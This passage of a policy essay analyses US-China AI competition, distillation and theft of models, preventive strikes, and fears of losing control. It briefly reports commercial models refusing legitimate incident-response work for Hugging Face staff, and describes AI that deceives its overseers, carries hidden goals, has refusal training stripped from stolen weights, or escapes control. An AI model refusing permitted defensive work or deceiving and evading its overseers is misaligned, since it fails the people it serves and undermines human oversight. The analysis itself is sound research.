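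The leader would worry that the laggard would break whatever promises it made in return for the model. A weak laggard could easily promise not to build up its forces, then break that promise once the model had made it strong. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can cause a war even when both sides know everything about each other. A bargain over chips would be more reliable than one over intentions, because data centers take years to build and other states can watch them. The laggard could accept inspectors at its largest data centers in exchange for access to the model, and the leader could withdraw access if the inspectors had to leave.

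*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a series of game models to include shared dangers such as misuse, loss of control and proliferation, and finds that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation. Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and assurance instead of threats of war. According to CNAS, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

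### How a leader could show restraint

A leader that decides not to exploit its lead still has to convince its rival of this, because the rival might otherwise attack first. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so easily. They argue that such a promise would serve American interests, because a war with a near-equal would be extremely damaging even if the United States was likely to win. They note that the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of victory during the Cold War.

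Peaceful statements are weak evidence of a government's intentions, because a government that planned to exploit its lead would make them too. Spending money to show peaceful intent doesn't help much either. Suppose a peaceful government would pay up to 30 units to avoid a preventive attack. An aggressive government might pay up to 80, because an attack would also end its chance of dominance. It would therefore match any payment the peaceful government was willing to make, and the rival would learn nothing from the spending.

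A promise is useful only if breaking it would hurt the leader more than keeping it. Public commitments do this to some extent, since a government that breaks its word loses its reputation. But a state that dominated the world might no longer care about its reputation, and its voters might not punish it for deceiving an adversary. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. They also describe a type shift problem, in which the people who make a promise may leave office or change their minds once dominance is within reach.

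The more practical proposals include appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, writing that principle into the documents that tell AI models how to behave, and giving Congress more say over the use of force. One proposed war powers law covered only combat by members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. It might not cover an AI-run cyberattack, which could involve no soldiers and take only a few hours.

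Their more speculative ideas would put something valuable at risk. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. Acting at once was worth 50 to the leader in the earlier example, so it would no longer be worthwhile if it meant losing chips worth 60. The arrangement would work only if the United States could not retake the chips by force before the host acted. Another drawback for a leader that fears theft is that the weights of any model running on those chips would be abroad, where its own security services would have less control.

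Expected theft does solve one problem with such a deposit. If the leader got its property back on a fixed date, it could behave well until then and attack the next day. But a leader that expects to lose its lead in nine months would no longer have that lead if it waited two years for its deposit. Patell and Guest make the broader point that a rival which expects the American lead to be temporary only needs a promise that will last until it has caught up.

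A shorter promise isn't necessarily easier to keep, though. A leader with a lasting advantage loses little by waiting another month, but one that expects theft may never get another chance to act. Its rival will know this, and may trust the promise least just before the lead disappears. The penalty for breaking the promise would have to be largest in those last months, when the leader is also most likely to think acting is worth the penalty.

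The most ambitious proposal is for the leader to make an attack impossible, for example by building AI that always refuses to help with one. Nobody knows how to guarantee such refusals. Other countries would also have to verify that the leader had no secret model that would help, which might require inspections that exposed the methods the leader wanted to protect. And anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse, so a stolen copy could still be used for an attack.

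## Unequal leakage between open and closed national AI sectors

The argument from theft assumes that whichever state leads in AI will leak its models to its rival. The evidence for this comes mostly from American laboratories, and China might guard a leading model better. A country's developers may also leak a model by publishing its weights, selling access to its answers, or letting spies in through their employees, research and suppliers. The United States and China differ in each of these ways, so calling either country simply open or closed can be misleading.

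### How open each country is

China is more open than the United States in publishing model weights. Over six months in 2026, Hugging Face users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 3 billion times, compared with 418 million downloads for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's, according to *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google* (Zhang, 2026). Downloads measure popularity, not ability, but Chinese companies also publish models close to the frontier. The US AI Action Plan of 2025 supports open-weight models, and OpenAI published some that year (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*), but the leading American companies keep their best models closed.

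Access to a model's answers is harder to restrict. American companies sell answers worldwide and try to exclude China, but Chinese companies get in through intermediaries. Chinese companies sell answers too, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can produce as many answers as they like without the developer knowing. So Chinese models are at least as exposed to distillation as American ones. But the laggard gains more from distillation because it is copying a better model.

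There is less public evidence about leaks through insiders, research and suppliers. American laboratories aren't secure against top state hackers, hire from many countries and depend on outside contractors. China controls its people more tightly. Williams reports in *The Spectator* that the Chinese authorities blocked Meta's $2 billion takeover of Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, and stopped its two founders from leaving the country. The Straits Times reported in *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) that officials also talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about tougher penalties for stealing AI technology.

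China's AI sector is also vulnerable to theft because it relies on foreign tools and data centers. American officials say that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code to write and analyze its internal software. Some of its code may therefore have passed through an American company's servers. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centers, which American spies might find easier to enter than sites in China. Neither case shows that the United States has obtained a Chinese model. China is probably harder to penetrate than the United States, but nobody outside the intelligence services can say by how much.

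### The September advisory on distillation

The most detailed official account of Chinese copying is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which the NSA, CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency) and the FBI published on September 8. The agencies allege that six Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models through millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. A billion tokens is about 750 million English words. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction.

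| Company | Alleged period | What it allegedly copied |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | From late 2024 | Reasoning and specialist skills from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, for its V3 and R1 models |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | GPT-4o data for Kimi K2; Claude Fable 5 data for Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Programming and customer-service skills from Claude and GPT-5, for Qwen |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Reasoning and programming skills from Claude and Gemini, for M2 |
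| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Programming and agent skills from Claude and GPT, for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus |

The companies allegedly hid their requests by sending them through cloud providers, resellers and a gray market of intermediaries called "transfer stations". Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and software switched routes whenever an American company blocked one. The agencies advise American companies to look for such patterns, share what they learn and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers.

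The agencies' most important allegation for the argument from theft is that distillation gives Chinese companies "significantly shorter AI development timelines", though they don't say how much shorter. They also call distillation the core of these companies' strategy. If that is right, China's independent catch-up time G would be far longer without distillation. The agencies say that distillation also lowers costs, and that DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

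Some dates in the advisory are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the American models that DeepSeek allegedly used for R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and those two models came out that August and September. They could only have helped with later versions, and they also fall outside the period the agencies give, which ends in mid-2025. These errors are a reason to be cautious about how much distillation contributed to any particular model, though they don't refute the main allegation.

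The next day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said she hadn't read the reports and credited China's progress to self-reliance and openness to cooperation (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026). The ministry didn't rebut the specific claims, and neither did the companies, as far as is publicly known (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026).

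The Commerce Ministry gave a more substantial reply. It called the accusations groundless but mostly defended distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, as Xinhua reported in *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies. It also said the accusations had no legal basis. American law does seem unsettled on this point, since Anthropic wants Congress to make clear that such copying is illegal. A bill to identify and punish foreign copiers passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in April, according to CNAS (2026).

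The American and Chinese governments therefore disagree more about whether distillation is wrong than about whether it happens. This makes distillation more useful than theft for reassuring a rival, because China can say openly that its companies will keep learning from American models.

### Why distillation only partly limits a lead

A company can distill a model only if it can get answers from that model. If the leader uses a new model internally for six months before selling access, and the laggard then needs four months to collect answers and train on them, the laggard gets its copy ten months after the model's completion. If the leader never releases the model, the laggard can't distill it.

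Distillation also transfers only part of the original's ability. Suppose that every six months the leader's research adds 10 points on a capability index, while the laggard's own research adds 6. Without distillation, the gap would grow by 4 points every six months. If the laggard then uses distillation to close half the gap each time, the gap stops growing but never closes. It settles at 4 points after each round of distillation, because each six months of research widens it to 8 and distillation halves it again.

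The remaining gap depends on how well the leader defends its answers and how fast its research moves, and a change in either could make a tolerable gap dangerous. If better defenses let the laggard close only a quarter of the gap each time, it settles at 12 points instead of 4. If the leader's research speeds up to 20 points every six months while the laggard's stays at 6, the gap settles at 14, even though the laggard still closes half of it each time by copying.

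A laggard will also be able to copy some skills more fully than others. A company can easily collect answers to ordinary programming questions, but the leader's models may refuse to answer questions about attacking power grids or designing missiles. If dominance depends on those skills, distillation could make the two countries' commercial models look similar while leaving a large military gap. Stolen weights don't have this limitation, because the thief can remove the refusals.

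Anthropic argues that tighter chip controls would hinder distillation as well as ordinary training, because Chinese laboratories need a minimum amount of compute to distill effectively. This argument is correct but incomplete, since the minimum may be low for small models.

In Foreign Affairs' *China's AI Heist*, Jared Dunnmon writes that open-weight models are moving from data centers to laptops and phones, where they can write code and act for their users without contacting a remote server. Dunnmon wants the United States to counter what the article calls unauthorized distillation, and the shift he describes helps explain why such copying is hard to undo. If a Chinese company distills an American model and publishes the result, the American company can close the copier's accounts but can't retrieve the copies people have downloaded. However, models small enough for a laptop are much weaker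 than the best ones, so they wouldn't reassure a state that feared domination by a rival with frontier models.

### Whether the strongest Chinese models are still open

When a Chinese company publishes the weights of its best model, American spies have less to steal. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and had published the weights by November 5, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It had published K3's weights 11 days after that model's launch. The United States thus obtained both models within about two weeks of their launch, without espionage. Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 AI chips, which is too many for most small organizations but a number an American laboratory can easily supply.

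Kimi K3.1 Pro was probably China's most capable public model when it came out. Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 53 each (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). American companies have since released better models.

Alibaba broke with this practice on November 16, when it launched Qwen4-Max without publishing the weights. It had published the weights of earlier Qwen flagships. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company claimed the model outperformed K3.1 Pro in programming, but that its own charts were mixed. Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 on one programming test, slightly ahead of Opus 5.5 at 74.2. On another it scored 48.5, against 59.6 for Opus 5.5 and 67.2 for Kimi K3.1. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*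 (2026) reports that Alibaba would soon publish smaller versions.

In early December 2026, at least one of China's strongest models was open and another was closed. Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping their best models proprietary. Moonshot's releases since then show that not all of them are doing this, although Alibaba's decision suggests that the trend is real.

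Even an open release may not show everything a Chinese company can do. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls K3.1 Pro the company's most capable open-weight model in its size class, so the company could have a better unpublished one. Moonshot also cut hacking data from the model's training before releasing the weights, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The company could presumably train a version with that data for the Chinese government. American analysts who study the published model therefore see only a lower bound on China's abilities, especially at cyberattacks.

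The Chinese government hasn't decided how open its AI sector should remain. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also, as Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, for security and control. Some observers took the call for open source as settled policy, while Webster argues that Beijing insists on having both openness and control. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, reported that month that Beijing was considering controls on model weights, training data and chip designs. By October it had proposed new export controls on AI. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal as a signal that Beijing can stop the release of open models, although it wasn't doing so then. Beijing couldn't recall models that were already released, such as K3.1 Pro.

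### When only one side leaks

Theft and publication affect the risk of a strike only when they bring the laggard closer to the leader. In the running example, the chance of stealing the leader's model in time cut the probability of domination from 70% to about 15%, and a strike would cost the laggard 20. The results depend almost entirely on whether the leader leaks:

| Who leaks | Probability that the leader dominates | Expected benefit of a strike to the laggard |
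|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.70 | 35 |
| Only the leader | 0.15 | 8 |
| Only the laggard | 0.70 or slightly more | 35 or slightly more |
| Both | 0.15 or slightly more | 8 or slightly more |

If only the leader leaks, the two sides become more equal, and a strike is no longer worth its cost of 20. Supporters of the argument have this case in mind, and it is fairly close to the present situation if American laboratories are as easy to penetrate as the evidence suggests.

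If only the laggard leaks, the leader keeps its whole advantage and may even move slightly faster by picking up the laggard's ideas. If China published every model while the United States successfully guarded its own, China would have as much reason to fear domination as before. Its openness would reassure the Americans that it had no hidden model ahead of theirs, but China would be the one deciding whether to strike a more advanced rival.

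Reassuring the leader still has some value. If American officials could inspect every leading Chinese model, a false rumor that a Chinese laboratory had overtaken the United States would be less likely to lead them to sabotage it. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their models, that protection would disappear, and the silence itself could alarm American officials.

Suppose American analysts think there is a 5% chance that China has a secret model far ahead of their own. China would certainly stop publishing if it had one, and there is a 20% chance that its companies would stop for commercial reasons if it didn't. When publication stops, the analysts should raise their estimate from 5% to about 21%. If they expect such a model to bring dominance, 21% is too low to justify the strike in the example, which needed 40%, but it is above the 10% at which a covert cyberattack became worthwhile.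 If Alibaba stopped publishing its models so that it could charge more for them, it could therefore make an attack more likely even though China's capabilities had not changed.

### A leaky leader overtaken by a closed rival

A state that steals its rival's discoveries and keeps its own secret can overtake that rival, because it has both sets of discoveries and the rival has only one. Suppose the leader discovers 10 useful training methods a year and the laggard gets them nine months late, so that it starts 7.5 methods behind. If the laggard also discovers five methods a year that the leader doesn't know, it will draw level after 18 months and then pull ahead. If the leader learned the laggard's methods with the same nine-month delay, it would stay about four methods ahead.

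This calculation is about methods, which are easier to combine than weights. Nobody can simply merge two large models into one with the strengths of both, but a thief can get a similar result by training a stolen model further with its own methods and data. China's shortage of compute would slow it at every stage, so the United States could leak methods and weights for years without losing its lead. The danger would be greater if China solved its chip problem while American security remained poor.

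The former leader would then be behind and couldn't count on theft to catch up. If China had a closed model that American spies couldn't reach, the prospect of theft would give the United States no reason to hold back from a strike. The United States might strike even before China overtook it, while its advantage in AI would still help the attack succeed. A leader that leaks to a secretive rival may be more dangerous than one that leaks to an open rival, even if both rivals have the same opportunity to steal.

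However, the United States is better placed than China to catch up. Because it has much more compute, its laboratories could plausibly match a Chinese model on their own within months, even if Chinese security kept American spies out for years. That compute would also let the United States put a stolen model to full use soon after getting it. China can probably steal American models fairly easily, but has fewer chips on which to use them.

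A closed Chinese lead would be most frightening if it came from a method that American researchers couldn't work out. Published weights might not reveal the method, but they would still give the United States a copy of the model to use and study. The leading Chinese companies began publishing while they were behind, so their current openness is weak evidence that they would publish such a model. A company that is behind publishes partly to win users from a better competitor, and it would have less need to do that once it led. The Chinese government would also have a much stronger reason to stop publication.

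### Who is delayed when developers withhold a model

Leakage is also unequal among other countries and organizations. Commey compares sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, with ordinary defenders, such as small companies and volunteer programmers. When a developer withholds a model, both look for a substitute, but state agencies can steal the weights or distill the model, and many defenders can't. Secrecy can therefore delay defenders more than it delays the adversaries it is meant to stop.

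Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance of getting an adequate substitute, at a rate of λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years. With future years discounted at a rate ρ, the total value of the time a group spends with the capability is

λ ÷ [ρ(λ + ρ)]

Discounted access rises with λ, so withholding favors adversaries exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 per year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. With ρ at 0.35, adversaries get the equivalent of 2.09 years of access and defenders 1.90.

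When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's staff tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models. The models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands, so the staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model running on machines they controlled. The refusals came from safeguards and not from a decision to withhold a model, but the effect on the defenders was similar. In this case, Chinese openness also directly helped an American company.

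Governments sometimes hope to solve this problem by giving a model to selected defenders before anyone else, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The head start helps only if the defenders finish their repairs before the adversary gets a substitute. At Commey's illustrative rates, a typical selected defender with a one-year head start would have about a 70% chance of finishing in time. If good spying let the adversary get a substitute in three months on average, even though the developer published nothing, and the defender needed two years on average, that chance would be 11%, and a longer head start would barely raise it.

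Developers still have reason not to publish everything. Small-time attackers have few substitutes, so publication gives them almost the full benefit of the model. Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, giving defenders a head start in 31.3%, permanently controlling access in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These figures aren't probabilities, and they changed a great deal with the range of assumptions. With the widest range, controlled access was best in 32.3% of combinations, almost as often as safeguarded publication.

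The model also leaves out strikes and domination, because it evaluates a developer's policy for society as a whole. Its account of unequal access still matters for the argument from theft, because if American models leak only to China, the two superpowers may stay close while every other country falls behind, including some that have nuclear weapons but lack good spies or enough chips. Open Chinese models narrow that gap, but only up to the level of what China chooses to publish.

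### Whether to cut the flow

Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view of leakage from supporters of the argument. Its essay on 2028 describes two futures. In one, the United States has stopped chip smuggling, restricted China's use of foreign data centers and disrupted distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China doesn't match the best 2028 models until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the United States has left these routes open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

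Anthropic prefers the larger lead because it thinks democracies should set the rules for AI, and because China could use advanced models for repression and cyberattacks. It also argues that a close race would push companies to release models before testing them properly, and that China would be more willing to cooperate on safety if it were far behind. A supporter of the argument from theft would worry that a lead of 12 to 24 months might be enough to bring dominance, or at least to make China fear it.

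Commey's treatment of substitutes shows how much this depends on which routes the United States closes. When a state has several independent routes to a model, their rates add up. Suppose China would need 24 months on average to match an American model by its own research, 24 months by distillation, and 12 months by stealing the weights and learning to use them. The yearly rates are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, or 2 in total, so the average wait is six months. If the leader needs 12 months for a decisive advantage, the possibilities are:

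| Routes the United States closes | China's average wait | Chance that the wait exceeds 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 14% |
| Distillation | 8 months | 22% |
| Theft | 12 months | 37% |
| Distillation and theft | 24 months | 61% |

Closing distillation alone adds only two months, because China can still steal the weights, but closing it after theft has become impossible adds 12 months. The example overstates the value of distillation by treating a distilled model as an adequate substitute. It also treats the routes as independent, although a crackdown on one could prompt China to put more effort into another.

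Anthropic's recommendations concentrate on chips, foreign data centers and distillation, and don't include better protection for weights. If the United States followed them, theft would matter more to China than it does now, because Chinese companies would have fewer other ways to keep up. Fewer chips would also make a stolen model harder to use. China's leaders might respond by spending more on espionage, or they might stop trying to catch up and turn to sabotage.

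Closing only one route keeps the probability of domination below the 40% at which the strike in the earlier example becomes worthwhile, but closing both raises it to 61%. Anthropic describes an overwhelming American advantage in 2028 as "a powerful deterrent to aggression". Such a lead may deter aggression once it exists, but China's best chance to prevent it would come while the United States was still building it.

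## Strikes motivated by fear of losing control or of misuse

A state that did not fear domination might still attack a rival's AI project because its leaders expected the AI to escape its developers' control, or expected terrorists and criminals to get hold of it. The argument from theft leaves out both fears, because it rests on the assumption that fear of domination is the laggard's only reason to strike.

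Governments have used force over fears of misuse before. In August 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at a Sudanese pharmaceutical factory that it suspected of making a nerve-gas ingredient for al-Qaeda. In 2003 it invaded Iraq, partly on the grounds that Saddam Hussein might give terrorists weapons of mass destruction. The evidence against the factory was weak, and Iraq turned out to have no such weapons. Neither Sudan nor Iraq could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so these cases are poor evidence that the same fear would lead anyone to attack the United States or China.

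The strike inequality needs another term to include these fears. Let H be the probability that the rival's AI causes a disaster, W the loss the laggard would suffer from it, and h the chance that a strike would prevent it. A strike then pays when

s × P × V + h × H × W > C

In the running example, expected theft cut the first term to 7.5, well below the 20 that the laggard would lose by striking. Suppose the laggard's leaders also see a 5% chance of a disaster ten times as bad as domination, so W is 1,000, and think a strike has a 50% chance of preventing it. The second term is 25 and the total is 32.5, so they attack even though they expect to steal the model. With these figures, any chance of disaster above 2.5% would be enough to make them attack.

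### Why theft doesn't remove these fears

Theft reassures a laggard by making it nearly as strong as the leader, but matching the leader does not protect it from an AI that neither of them controls. If training has given the model harmful hidden goals, the copy has them too. The thief will probably also supervise its copy less well, because the weights don't include many of the developer's safeguards, such as software that screens requests, systems that monitor the model's behavior, and staff who know its quirks.

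Suppose the leader has a 10% chance of losing control of its model and the thief has a 20% chance of losing control of the copy. Theft then at least doubles the chance that either loses control, from 10% to 28% if the two accidents are independent, or to 20% if the thief loses control in every case in which the leader would.

A stolen copy is also harder to shut down. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how the US government would cope with three hypothetical emergencies, and warned that the theft of a powerful model's weights could significantly undermine the government's response. The US government can order an American company to turn off its model. To stop a copy in another country, it would have to learn that the copy existed and then persuade that country's government, which might deny having the copy, to shut it down.

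In one of their scenarios, an AI makes a company's research ten times faster, but tests suggest it can almost reliably deceive the scientists who oversee it. The company isn't sure its safeguards are good enough, but it puts the system to work on AI research anyway because it fears a less careful competitor would otherwise overtake it. The scenario is a planning aid, not evidence of how companies behave. A foreign state with a stolen copy could be such a competitor, which would leave the leader less time for safety work.

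Theft also makes misuse more likely, because criminals can then steal the model from two places. If each holder has a 5% chance per year of letting it leak, the chance of a leak in any year rises from 5% to almost 10%. A thief that wants to keep its advantage will guard the copy, perhaps better than the company did. But a single leak might be enough, because a terrorist group could do great harm with one copy on a few dozen chips.

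A laggard that really fears the AI can decide not to steal it, or steal it and never run it. But this removes only the danger the laggard would have added. Other countries' spies could still take the same model, and the laggard's own generals may not share its caution.

The leader might also attack a thief for safety reasons. If American officials learned that another country was running a stolen copy of their most dangerous model without monitoring, they might strike that country's data centers even if they were willing to accept it as an equal.

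### How widely people hold these fears

Many prominent researchers take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, signed a Center for AI Safety statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That year Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI on human feedback, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 50%, according to Wasil and colleagues.

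In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies and countries to cooperate in pacing the development of frontier AI. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) recounts these warnings but worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill one another, so even a skeptic about AI takeover can fear misuse.

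Hubinger's figure is at least four times the 2.5% that made a strike worthwhile in the example. But it covers the danger from all AI, and destroying one project would remove only part of that danger. It is also one researcher's estimate, and the governments that decide whether to strike may not share it.

Chinese officials discuss the risk of losing control of AI. China's 2024 AI safety framework covered it, and a 2025 version went into more detail, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026). President Xi has also stressed the need to keep AI under human control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers described. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published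 an essay listing six main risks from AI. Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026) notes that one was a threat to the security of the country's political regime.

But these officials don't conclude that AI development should slow down. When American executives called for a slowdown that month, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Beijing seems to regard the loss of control as a problem for regulators. ChinaTechNews describes Chinese unease about closed American models such as Mythos, but this unease is about China's national security and is closer to the fear of domination.

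The American government's views are harder to determine. Vice President JD Vance dismissed AI regulation in September 2026, according to a Guardian report that Franzen cites, but a politician can dislike regulation and still think AI is dangerous. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND sessions in which a simulated National Security Council had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

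Fear of misuse, particularly in biology, has more support among former officials and security specialists. Guerra (2026) points out in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that scientists have used AI to produce new viruses. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) mentions five cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which users hid which country they were in while asking its models for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) wants clear triggers for action before a crisis, because voluntary safeguards aren't enough.

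Neither government has publicly threatened to attack a foreign AI project because the AI might escape or terrorists might get it. One serious accident could quickly change that, and it could also give hawks a pretext. *Is AI really getting out of control?* (Krasodomski, 2026), written for the think tank Chatham House, urges governments to take Anthropic's warning seriously without using it as cover for more rivalry with Beijing. A state that received a safety ultimatum from its main competitor would have good reason to question the motive.

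### Sabotage as a way to hold AI back

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risk of extinction from AI, has considered whether threats of sabotage could keep AI from becoming too dangerous. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a "Threat of Sabotage" regime, much like MAIM, in which the threat of attack keeps every state's AI weak. They say that fear of a rival's misaligned AI could motivate the sabotage as well as fear of its power. They rate the risks of this regime against three alternatives:

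| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting harmful regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt on frontier AI | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American government project to lead the world | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are their own judgments, and they openly favor the halt. They rate loss of control as less likely under threats of sabotage than under light regulation, because AI would develop more slowly, but they think war would be more likely.

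The regime would require each project to keep out terrorists and criminals but let rival states see its progress and, if necessary, sabotage it. That level of security is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, and American laboratories have almost reached it. But a rival that can get in to observe a project can often steal its weights too, so a project open enough for this regime would probably also be open to theft.

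Theft would then make the regime less stable. Barnett and Scher say states must be able to detect and stop a dangerous project within its "breakout time", the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. A large training run needs many thousands of chips, so rivals have a good chance of noticing it. If a little extra training could make an existing model dangerous, rivals might have almost no warning. A thief would already have the model and could do the extra training in a small, hidden data center.

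Barnett and Scher suggest that countries might have to delete any AI that can automate AI research, and they accept that this would be hard to verify. Verification would be close to impossible if several spy agencies might have copies. Sabotage could also become less effective with use, since the victim learns from each attack what to fix.

They also argue that even if the United States and China could convince each other that neither would seek dominance, both might rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it. Theft might similarly ease their fear of each other, but the rush could continue.

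### Whether a shared danger leads to agreement

An uncontrolled AI would threaten the leader as well as the laggard, so the fear of losing control gives them a reason to cooperate that the fear of domination doesn't. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) bases its case against an American race to superintelligence on this shared threat. It argues that anyone who thinks the race is worth winning should also think it very dangerous, but it doesn't estimate how likely a loss of control is.

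An AI that could defeat any army would threaten its own makers if it escaped. A lead is also most likely to become decisive if AI improves extremely fast, which would give its developers the least time to find ways to control it. So the people who find expected theft most reassuring, because they think a monopoly on superintelligence would be decisive, should also worry most about the AI itself.

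Katzke and Futerman come close to stating the argument from theft. They write that an American project faces a dilemma, because its rivals may keep pace if espionage works and may attack if it doesn't. They also warn that strict security might require the project to concentrate its work in a few places, where one strike could do more damage. But they treat the chance that spies will succeed as a reason not to start the race, because the winner would gain less than it hoped and would still have to control the AI.

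One of their examples shows why a state might race despite the danger. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of the superintelligence it is about to build. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one instead. It considers that outcome equally bad whether or not China controls the AI, so it builds its own.

Expected theft can reverse that decision. If Chinese spies are sure to copy the American AI, and there is an independent 15% chance that China loses control of the copy, the total risk from building is 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or about 24%. Holding back is safer whenever the chance that China loses control exceeds about 11%. Expected theft can therefore act as a restraint, but what it discourages is the leader building the AI, and only if the leader takes the danger seriously.

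Root's RAND paper starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the two countries. Each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, although both would grow faster if they cooperated. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes makes the conflict worse. The effect of repeated play is unexpected, because repetition often makes cooperation easier in a prisoner's dilemma. Only the shared dangers that Root adds last might give the two countries a reason to work together to stop dangerous AI from spreading.

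A small example with invented payoffs shows how this could work. Suppose that a race by either country creates a danger that costs both of them 4, and that a second racer adds no further danger:

| What a country does | What its rival does | Its payoff without the danger | Its payoff with the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Holds back | 5 | 1 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | −4 |
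| Races | Races | 1 | −3 |

Without the danger, a country does better to race whatever its rival does. The danger makes holding back the better choice if the rival also holds back, but a country still does better to race if its rival races. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, because both sides want the same outcome but each needs some confidence that the other will hold back.

The worse a state thinks a race would be, the less confidence it needs that its rival will hold back. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, mutual racing 1, racing alone 2 and holding back alone 0. A state should hold back if it sees more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that chance would have to be above 50%. Their claim that the analysis holds even for a mild preference for mutual restraint is therefore correct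 about which outcome both sides want, but cooperation would be much more fragile.

Expected theft favors restraint because a country gains less from racing alone if it expects its models to be stolen. But theft also makes cheating easier, since a country could sign an agreement to stop training and secretly develop a stolen copy. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use, but they can't search every place where someone could hide a hard drive containing a model.

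Agreement also requires both governments to believe in the danger. A state that sees a 30% chance of catastrophe can't easily make a deal with a rival that sees a 1% chance, and might turn to sabotage when talks fail. The best evidence might come from testing the rival's model, but a state that had stolen it would struggle to present the results without admitting the theft. Progress has been modest. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement didn't require either side to give up any AI it was building.

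### What officials did about an AI-made virus

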